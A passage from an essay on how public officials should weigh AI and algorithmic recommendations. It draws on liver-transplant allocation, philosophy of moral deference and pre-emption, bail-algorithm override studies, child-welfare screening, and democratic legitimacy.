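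Medical researchers found the same pattern when they modelled the real score on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, together with synthetic data. Patients over 60 and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease. Without a transplant, the score's median prediction was 263 days of life for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, the median prediction was about 1,600 days for both groups, out of the 1,826 days in five years. The older patients' median score was therefore 1,317, compared with 706 for the younger ones. The American and Eurotransplant programmes did not prioritise patients by age. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the score's predictions less accurate.

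The five-year limit seems to have come from a lack of data. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers as saying that five years of follow-up data "were readily available" but longer follow-up was not. A patient group had warned in 2015, before the scheme began, that the limit would underestimate the benefit to younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues add that the limit makes nearly everyone's expected survival after a transplant look the same, at about four and a half years. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, so using it comes close to treating the sickest first.

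Younger patients were already waiting longer before 2018. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that the average gap in waiting time between patients aged 26 to 39 and those over 60 had grown from about 40 days to 156. Olive McGowan, NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, replied that the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list and "transplant those who are most in need". This is a serious defence, because a young patient may survive a wait that would kill an older one. But it justifies allocating livers by need, while the public description of the scheme emphasised benefit.

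The evidence on deaths is also mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for the list within a year of joining it. The share has ranged from 6% to 12% since, though the pandemic makes the comparison harder.

The score also had a plainly factual fault. According to Narayanan and colleagues, its waiting-list model predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise similar patients without it. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and the health service revised the model in 2022. Doctors could tell from what they knew about cancer that the original prediction was implausible. Longer follow-up could likewise establish how many years a 30-year-old gains from a transplant, but not how many of those years ought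 to count.

Someone could defend the five-year limit on moral grounds, since counting every future year would push older patients far down the list. Its defenders would have had to make that argument openly, and patients could then have answered it. In April 2025, seven patient groups asked for a review of how the score weights age, and wanted it to take account of quality of life during the wait (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). That September, PSC Support responded to a draft of the official review in *NLOS*, which supports the draft's recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable and to introduce appeals. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

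### What a moral insight would be

Sometimes people accept the same facts and still disagree morally. Suppose the valley's system recommends losing a whole harvest to keep the fish in the river from suffering. The farmers accept its predictions about the fish but think the recommendation is absurd. Whether the recommendation could still be an insight depends partly on what moral claims are about, which is the subject of metaethics.

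Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone feels or believes. On this view, the suffering of fish could matter a great deal even if no human had ever thought so. People could have missed this, as they once missed the existence of germs, and a system with no stake in the harvest might be the first to notice it. But the system could also be badly wrong, and measurements of the river would not show whether it was.

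Realists also need to explain why anyone's moral beliefs would match truths of this kind. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution favoured values that helped people survive and reproduce, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these were also the true ones. AI systems raise a similar problem, because developers train language models to predict human writing and to produce answers that people approve of. Neither kind of training obviously leads a model to moral truths that people have missed, although a model might still identify conclusions that follow from people's existing principles but that they have not drawn.

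Other philosophers think that moral truth depends on human attitudes. If it depended on the attitudes people have now, a verdict that nearly everybody rejected would almost certainly be false. On more plausible versions of the view, it depends on what people would accept if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. John Rawls described one way of thinking carefully, which he called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. On this view, the verdict about the fish would be an insight if the farmers would accept it after learning what fish feel and working out what their own views about cruelty imply.

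On this view, if nobody accepts a verdict on reflection, that is a reason to reject it, because no further fact could make it true. But the reflection has to be good enough. The farmers' rejection at one angry meeting would be weak evidence, since they have a harvest to lose and little time to think. Their acceptance would also be weak evidence if a highly persuasive system had talked them into it.

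Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes such as approval and disapproval, and do not describe facts the way claims about rainfall do. A. J. Ayer defended an early version in 1936, on which moral statements are neither true nor false. If he was right, a system might discover a leak, but it cannot discover in the same way that fish suffering matters. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn held that moral attitudes can still improve, because people can come to see their old ones as ignorant, inconsistent or callous. On this view, someone who calls the system's verdict an insight is endorsing it, and perhaps also the sensitivity to suffering that led her to accept it. The system could prompt this change in her attitudes whether or not it had attitudes of its own.

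The authority has to decide before philosophers settle this dispute, but it can ask for the argument behind the verdict, which would be useful on any of these views. A realist could check it for a false premise, someone who thinks morality depends on reflection could reflect on it, and an expressivist could see whether it changed her attitude.

### Views that once looked absurd

Later generations have often accepted moral claims that earlier ones found ridiculous. When Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor responded with a parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. His joke was that if women had rights, animals would have them too. Many people now accept that women have rights, and quite a few accept that animals do too. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing against criminal punishment for sex between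 men, but it did not appear in print until 1978.

These examples give people today good reason to doubt their sense of what is absurd. It would be surprising if every earlier generation had made serious moral mistakes and this one had made none. A public body should not reject a moral argument just because its conclusion sounds ridiculous.

These examples do not show that any particular ridiculous conclusion is likely to be right. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that slavery was good for workers of every race, and that view is still absurd. Suppose writers in 1800 had made 200 moral proposals that shocked their contemporaries, and people now accept 10 of them. Even if every later reform had come from those 200, 95% of the proposals would still have failed. People remember successes, such as Wollstonecraft's arguments and move 37 in Go, and forget most of the failures.

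New moral views can also win wide support and turn out to be terrible. Many educated reformers in the early twentieth century thought eugenics was progress, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one. People also draw up the usual list of moral advances using the values they hold now, which weakens it as evidence. A society that had adopted Fitzhugh's views might have counted him among its great reformers.

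Wollstonecraft argued that women were capable of reason, that their poor education explained much of what men despised in them, and that the case for the rights of man therefore applied to them as well. Opponents who accepted rights for men had to find a relevant difference between men and women, and they could check her claim about education by educating women. A strange verdict deserves much more attention if it follows from principles people already hold and facts they can check. If the planning system had given only its verdict, that the fish matter more than the harvest, the farmers would have had almost nothing to examine.

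### Do people prefer the machine's moral advice?

People may already think that AI gives better moral advice than experts do. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and rated moral explanations by GPT models above those written by a representative sample of Americans.

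The study measured perceived expertise, as its title indicates. The researchers had no independent list of right answers, so a high rating for correctness meant that the raters thought the answer was correct. Clear writing or a sympathetic tone could have raised the scores even if the moral judgement was no better.

Ratings are an especially poor way to detect moral insight. If an answer improved on what most people believe, most raters would probably mark it down, as readers in 1785 would have marked down Bentham. Someone who thinks that morality depends on human attitudes might give the ratings more weight, but raters who quickly score an advice column are not reflecting carefully. A family also cannot ignore a decision about its benefits the way readers can ignore a columnist.

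### Taking a moral view on trust

An official who has no good answer to a system's moral argument, or can't follow it, might still wonder whether to accept its conclusion. People readily take a chemist's word for the boiling point of alcohol, but many find it odd to believe that something is morally wrong only because somebody said so, even if that person is usually right.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has started to wonder whether she should. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she does not understand why, so she cannot explain it or work out what it implies about leather shoes. Hills thinks people have strong reasons to seek this understanding, partly because acting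 well involves responding to the reasons that make an action right.

Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why it seems strange for someone who has all the relevant non-moral facts to defer to another person on the moral question alone. If there are moral facts that some people know better than others, deferring to those people ought to be as ordinary as consulting a chemist. Part of the answer seems to be that a person who defers doesn't meet the ideal of doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Someone who avoids cruelty only because an adviser disapproves of it falls short of that ideal, even though he does no harm.

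David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that the people who might suffer from a wrong decision matter more than the moral achievement of the person deciding. He imagines deciding whether to support a war when a friend's judgement on such questions has proved more reliable than his own. If he rejects his friend's view so that he can work the matter out for himself, he accepts a greater risk of supporting an unjust war. Enoch can agree with Hills that something is lost when people defer and still think they should sometimes do so.

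Enoch's argument is persuasive when there is good evidence that the adviser is more reliable. He has that evidence about his friend because he has looked back at earlier disagreements and concluded that the friend was right. Viehoff allows for trust based on a record like this, but officials rarely have one for an AI system's moral verdicts.

Enoch's case for deferring is in one way stronger for officials than for private individuals. A benefits office does not exist to improve its staff's characters, and a disabled man who loses his home care is no better off because the official who cut it made her own judgment. If she had good evidence that the system weighed claimants' needs better than she did, disregarding its verdict would be hard to justify.

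But officials need moral understanding for the sake of the people they serve, not only for their own. Suppose a system recommends giving care to people who live alone before people who live with relatives. An official who understands that the aim is to help those without support will notice that a claimant who lives only with a violent brother has no support either. If she has taken the rule on trust, she may apply it to the claimant anyway, and she will struggle to explain the decision in a way he could challenge.

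Officials already defer on questions of value, too. The law may require a housing officer to put families with children first, even if she would rather start with the elderly. Her deference differs from Eleanor's because she can follow the law without believing its priorities are right. If she adopted an AI system's priorities instead, she would set aside the legislature's judgement as well as her own.

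Mistakes do more harm at scale. Enoch's friend might mislead one voter, but a system that sets priorities for every benefits office in a country could repeat a moral mistake in thousands of cases. Officials who had all taken its view on trust would find it hard to notice the mistake.

A system's moral objection can be useful before anyone has established that the system is reliable. If the objection is that a planned cut would be cruel to people who cannot speak for themselves, officials can look for those people and examine how the cut would affect them. Checking does little harm if the objection is mistaken. But acting on a verdict that somebody should lose care, money or liberty may harm that person greatly, so officials need a much better reason than the system's recommendation.

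## Should officials replace their own judgement with the system's?

An official may have good evidence that a system judges a certain kind of question better than she does. She can weigh its output alongside everything else she knows about the case, or she can adopt the output and set her own reasoning aside. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for the second option in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She extends Raz's account of pre-emption from political authority to belief, so that a trusted source's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. For example, a patient who accepts a cancer specialist's diagnosis in this way does not adjust it to fit her own hunch.

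Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this pre-emption view for AI systems. He defends a total-evidence view, on which people should treat a reliable system's output as a strong reason for belief and combine it with their other reasons. Under pre-emption, a judge who trusts a bail tool and sees a low risk score should stop asking herself whether the defendant seems dangerous. On Lange's view, she may keep asking, although her answer should seldom change her mind.

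### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption is based on the source's track record. If a system is right more often than an official, giving weight to her own view moves her towards the less reliable source. In the earlier example, the system was right in 95 cases out of 100 and the engineers in 80. The system alone was right in 19 cases, and the engineers alone in 4. Engineers who always followed the system would be right 95 times. If they overrode it in a random half of the disagreements, they would on average lose 9.5 right answers and gain 2, leaving 87.5.

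The engineers would do better if they could tell which disagreements to override. Let *s* be the share they override of the cases where only they are right, and *f* the share they override of the cases where only the system is right. They gain 4*s* right answers and lose 19*f*, so overriding helps only if *s* is more than 4.75 times *f*. For a system with reliability *a* and people with reliability *h*, the condition is

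*s*/*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *h*)/*h*]

The right-hand side is the same odds that showed who was more likely to be right in a disagreement. If the system improved to 99% accuracy while the engineers stayed at 80%, the engineers would have to be about 25 times as likely to override it when it was wrong as when it was right. Defenders of pre-emption doubt that people can be so selective.

The argument is weaker for estimates than for yes-or-no answers. Suppose the system's forecasts of the river's height are typically off by 10 centimetres and the engineers' by 20, and the errors are independent and don't tend to run high or low. Giving the system 80% of the weight and the engineers 20% reduces the typical error to about 8.9 centimetres, so including a less accurate forecast can improve accuracy. But the engineers have to get the weights roughly right, since a simple average would typically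 be off by about 11.2 centimetres. If the errors had a correlation above 0.5, giving the engineers any weight would make the forecast worse.

### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange thinks AI makes the usual objections to pre-emption more serious. People may take a system's strong record as a sign that its output already accounts for everything they know. They may also miss its failures, because it can fail without the hesitation or self-doubt a struggling human expert might show. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis gets no new reasons in return.

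A defender of pre-emption can answer much of this. People who overrate a system are mistaken about which sources are authorities, but that does not show they should second-guess a source that really is more reliable. The doctor does lose some understanding, but her patient may care more about getting the right diagnosis.

Lange's proposal is more useful to an official. He gives four grounds for withholding or reconsidering deference, and says the user should otherwise defer.

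| Ground | Example from the valley | Could a defender of pre-emption accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system | Testers tried the system only in wet years, and this is a drought | Yes, because it has no relevant record |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | Several bad recommendations followed faults in the same gauge | Yes, because its record no longer supports trusting it |
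| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A second system with an equally good record says to keep the water | Probably, because neither source is clearly better |
| The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | An engineer knows that a power company will empty its own reservoir upstream next week | Disputed |

This rule is closer to pre-emption than Lange's general statement of his view suggests, because under it the official should simply defer in an ordinary case. The two sides disagree mainly about the last ground. A defender of pre-emption can say that officials have always known things the system didn't, and that its record of outperforming them already reflects this. Lange can reply that average performance is a poor guide to a case in which the extra fact is decisive.

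### The broken-leg problem

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows him has just learned that he has broken his leg. She should ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because too few people in its data had one, but anyone can see that the injury will keep him at home.

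Meehl reviewed studies comparing experts with formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well, so he did not think experts should override them freely. He worried that people allowed to make exceptions, such as when a broken leg rules out the predicted behaviour, would see exceptions too often.

The condition on *s* and *f* explains the difference. People who the formula correctly predicts will go to the cinema almost never have a broken leg, so someone who overrides only for broken legs keeps *f* close to zero. A bail judge who overrides because a defendant looks shifty follows a much worse rule, since many people look shifty in court and still come back for trial. Lange's fourth ground covers both cases, because each involves evidence the system did not use. Whether officials should use that ground therefore depends on what kinds of extra evidence they act on in practice.

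### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a report from an algorithmic tool with a recommendation and two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended jailing about 16% of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to jail and 12% of those to release.

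The city suits the question because its judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. But a judge might override the tool because she is stricter than its designers, even if she does not dispute which defendants are risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among those defendants with the rate among the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

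They also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Which judge a defendant saw depended on the shift, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had gone free. They repeated this for a range of scores, which gave them a misconduct rate for the tool at each judge's release rate.

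On average, the misconduct rate among people judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the tool. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, with a standard error of about 6 points. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

A more surprising but much less certain claim is that 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random. That figure has a standard error of 14 points. It also depends on a small gap between the 15.9% misconduct rate among released defendants and an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, and that estimate has a standard error of 1 point.

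The 90% figure is more robust, although it also depends on extending the lines correctly. If the researchers had not used the near-random assignment of judges, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so judges caring more about serious crimes does not explain the result.

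### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones did for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges were harder on people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whom court staff had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although these flags did predict misconduct.

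The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. They were also more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions, and less likely to set money bail.

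These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers could not reliably identify the best 10% of judges, so their "high-skill" group includes every judge with more than about a 10% chance of beating the tool. Some of those judges probably did not beat it. Years of experience did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among several background characteristics, so it could be a coincidence.

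The influential 2018 study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* had already suggested that judges add a lot of noise. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated the results of letting it decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

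Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and it did better than the judges. Such a model applies a judge's habits consistently, so this suggests that many of her departures from those habits were mistakes. In a similar test, Angelova and colleagues found the same for weaker judges, but the better judges outperformed the model of their own habits. Their departures from those habits looked like noise but included useful information.

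### A trial in which the advice made little difference

Even if a tool could outperform judges, seeing its advice may not improve their decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that directly tested the effect of giving a judge such advice. The judge received scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, in randomly selected cases and decided the others without them.

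The advice made no detectable difference to accuracy. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge saw it, but the rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly between those cases and the ones where the judge did not see it. The 70% figure does not measure influence, because a judge might have made the same decision without the recommendation. With 1,891 cases, the trial could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

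The judge may also have been right not to rely on the tool more. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and found that the tool tended to be harsher than the judge when they disagreed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tool alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judge did without it, largely by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. On these numbers, pre-emption would have made decisions worse. Its defenders would not recommend it here, since officials should defer only to a system that is more reliable than they are. A city cannot assume that its tool is more reliable than its judges just because another tool outperformed judges elsewhere.

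Pretrial tools are usually modest predictors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six of them that measured how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't. The results ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk tools were associated with somewhat less jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on what courts do.

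### Screeners who caught wrong scores

The hotline workers who screen child-welfare reports in Allegheny County did much better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how the workers responded to wrong risk scores. The county's tool scores each report from 1 to 20. After its launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for details of a family's history, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

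Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the rest. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have treated all these reports alike.

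Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The county marks its riskiest cases as "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this mark. They were more willing to override the mark when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the reports marked by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, because the tool assesses only part of what matters.

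This finding is compatible with the one about bail judges. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could improve on a tool that worked as its designers intended, and most could not. The Allegheny workers were correcting a tool that had received bad data, and they could see the correct data on another screen. In Lange's terms, they had evidence that the system had not considered. But they do not seem to have known about the fault, so they must have noticed that particular families looked riskier than they had been scored.

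De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers benefited from being able to look up the original records and from having learned the job before the tool existed. They could not test either explanation because they were studying past decisions. If they are right, an agency that hires people to read scores and takes away their access to the records may lose this protection.

### Facts missing from the data

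Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for cases in which judges acted on facts that no tool had. They studied 22,361 bail cases in Harris County (Houston), Texas. For each of 21 magistrates, they built a set of small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's rulings well. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. About 18% of rulings did not match the prediction of any tree in the magistrate's set.

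The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these rulings. They traced every one to a mistake on a form, a record from outside the county, or a detail of the case that was missing from the database. In one, a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. This is close to a standard broken-leg case, because the database showed a missed court date, which normally suggests that someone will miss another, but he had been unable to attend.

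In two other cases the database listed the same offence, an assault on a family member. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. The magistrate released the first man on a personal bond but not the second. A tool given only the name of the offence could not have told the cases apart.

These examples show that judges often have information that a database lacks, but they don't show that judges use it well. The magistrates were not overriding a tool, and the study had no data on what defendants did afterwards. Nearly every hearing includes some detail that nobody recorded, so finding one in a case with a surprising ruling doesn't prove that it caused the ruling. Each magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. They should have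 agreed more often if they were all responding sensibly to the facts.

### Why people override badly or too rarely

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two opposite tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. A pilot may miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or a doctor may order an unnecessary test because the software suggested it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the people using it. Difficult tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while being accountable for the result seems to reduce it.

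In the courts, relying on tools too little seems more common than relying on them too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find high rates of override and no sign that judges use tools as a shortcut. In Virginia, sentencing recommendations lost influence over time. But most of the tools in these studies are simple scores. Officials may find it harder to reject a recommendation that comes with fluent reasons, so these findings are weak evidence of how they will treat the language models that agencies use now.

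People can also follow advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports Dutch experiments that tested this. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later experiment with civil servants did not find the same pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

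Bail decisions in Kentucky show why selective adherence matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's finding that judges there were more likely to override a low or moderate risk score and set money bail when the defendant was black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. The gap between black and white defendants grew after the state began using the scores, partly because of how judges departed from them.

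Incentives can distort overrides even when the official has judged the case correctly. A judge's decision to release someone may become widely known if that person then commits a violent crime, but nobody can identify which of the people she jailed would have been harmless. In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright argues that a recommendation to release protects judges from blame if something goes wrong. Her evidence suggests that such recommendations made Kentucky judges more lenient for this reason, separately from any effect of the information in the score.

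Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model the opposite danger in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, an official suffers more for a mistake she makes against the system's advice than for the same mistake made by following it, so she may follow a recommendation even when she correctly believes it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should sometimes withhold its recommendation, so that officials don't lose protection or reputation by using their own judgement.

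Fear of a public mistake could explain many of the harsh overrides in Angelova and colleagues' data, but not the lenient ones. The judges' overrides were split fairly evenly between jailing people the tool recommended releasing and releasing people it recommended jailing. By contrast, court staff in the same city could also recommend departing from the tool, and when they did, they nearly always recommended a harsher decision.

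### People and AI working together

Laboratory experiments cover many more tasks than bail decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

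How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. People who outperformed the AI also seem to have been better at knowing when to trust it.

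That pattern is a problem for the total-evidence view. The people in the hotel-review experiment had more evidence than the AI, because they had both its answer and their own impressions, but they would have done better to ignore their impressions. An ideal reasoner can never expect to do worse with more evidence, because she can give the useless part no weight. Most people are not ideal reasoners, and the experiments suggest they give their own views too much weight when the AI is better. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used volunteers with little training, so they may understate what practised officials can do.

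Field studies outside the courts have also had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew when a guideline didn't apply. An override by someone with real expertise and a personal stake in the result may be much better than the average override.

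### Which officials should defer, and in which cases

The total-evidence view is the more plausible account of what it is rational to believe. A fact that a formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, still matters even if the formula is usually right. But the evidence favours something close to pre-emption as a working rule for most officials who make many similar factual predictions and have a system that has proved more accurate than they are. Most of the bail judges had more information than the tool but still made worse decisions.

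Such a rule still needs exceptions, and Lange's first three are easy to defend. His fourth is too broad as he states it, because almost every file contains something that the system plausibly did not use. It would be safer to require a specific, checkable fact that was missing from the system's data and whose effect is clear from something other than the official's impression of the case. The fact that the Harris County defendant was in custody elsewhere would qualify, but a defendant's manner in court or a crime that somebody else committed last week would not.

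An official who finds such a fact may not have to choose between the system's judgement and her own. Lange suggests giving the fact to the system and asking for a new assessment. This was impossible with most of the bail tools, which score a fixed list of factors, but is easy with a language model that can read a note about the defendant's custody. If the new assessment resolves her objection, she has corrected an input without having to decide how much weight the fact deserves. As systems read more of the file, officials will know fewer facts that the systems lack, and a larger share of their overrides will rest on impressions.

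Officials who are better than the system should have more freedom to override it, but agencies will struggle to identify them. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 610 cases each, including about 110 overrides, which was too few to assess most judges individually. Agencies can probably learn more by studying the reasons for overrides. If every judge who overrode the tool because of an out-of-state address recorded that reason, the court could combine their cases and find out whether the reason was a good one.

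If an agency has not compared the system with its own staff on the same kind of case, neither view supports automatic deference. Officials should treat the output as advice and keep making their own assessments, as the judge in the randomised trial did. They should also keep practising on some cases without the system, since Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose the skills they need to notice its errors. The Allegheny workers had those skills from years of working without scores, but their replacements may not.

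All these studies measured overrides in general, and few of the outputs would have looked absurd to anyone. The valley's engineers face a surprising output in conditions the system may never have handled before, and in the earlier example only 40% of the outputs that looked absurd to them turned out to be right. That record is evidence of recurring error in this class of output, which is one of Lange's grounds for withholding deference and one that Zagzebski could also accept. So neither view implies that the engineers should adopt the release on the strength of the system's overall record.

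## What does legitimacy require besides good results?

Suppose the engineers' doubts about the release were unfounded. The dam was weak, the release saved the town, and for the next ten years the planning system managed the valley's water better than the authority ever had. A farmer who lost his harvest in that first dry season could accept all of this and still complain that nobody had asked him about the release or could tell him why it happened.

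Three labels from political science help to sort such complaints, as *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains. Input legitimacy comes from how decision-makers get their power, which in a democracy comes ultimately from voters. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems that people want solved. Process legitimacy, which specialists call throughput legitimacy, comes from how officials make and apply rules. Voters control much of the European Union only indirectly, so its defenders have relied on output legitimacy, pointing to achievements such as the common market.

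Engel treats these mainly as descriptions of why people accept power, but the same labels can also classify reasons that might justify it. Ten good years give the planning system output legitimacy if people in the valley agree on what good water management is, but they don't show that anyone with the right to do so gave the system its role. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, sets a demanding test for this. Officials may interfere with someone's freedom or property only if a statute allows it, and they must owe their posts to a government that parliament put in office. A parliament could pass a statute about the planning system, but it is unclear what it would mean for software to hold a post. German practice does sometimes let private bodies use public powers, and superior expertise can justify the exception, so good results can strengthen a claim to input legitimacy without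 settling it.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. On basic political questions, officials owe citizens public reasons, which people with different religions and philosophies can follow and weigh. An official who released the water because God told her to would not have given a public reason, even if she had always been right before. A similar problem seems to arise if her only reason is that the system recommended it.

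Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell that those in power are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. It is not enough for good reasons to exist. Governments that rely on AI must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the part the software played, and they owe this explanation to the whole community as well as to the person affected. The townspeople gained from the release, but they too are entitled to know how the authority chose whose water to use, because it acted in their name.

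A system can be accurate without supplying reasons of this kind. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, imagines a program that predicts which shoes people will like from the fruit they buy for breakfast. A shop could use it without a problem, but Bell doubts that people would accept a law based on such a link, even if it predicted well, because courts expect a sensible connection between the trait a rule singles out and the harm it prevents. If a benefits agency cut some people's hours of home care because it found that grapefruit buyers needed less, it might make few mistakes. But a claimant could not see what her breakfast had to do with her care, so she could not argue that the rule should not apply to her.

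Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, two scholars of administrative law, offer a strong reply in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), arguing that an agency can usually give adequate reasons by explaining what it designed an algorithm to achieve and how it checked that the algorithm works, without tracing every step of the calculation. Officials' own thinking is often just as hard to see into, so a fair comparison is with real bureaucracies, not ideal ones. Similarly, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, and most patients think good trial results are reason enough to take it.

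This reply works when the public has chosen the aim and outsiders can measure success. "Independent auditors found that this system predicts floods better than our engineers" is a reason any resident can assess. The reply doesn't work for the value placed on a harvest, which no audit can confirm. It also gives a reason for using the system in general, but the farmer wants to know why he was the one who lost his water.

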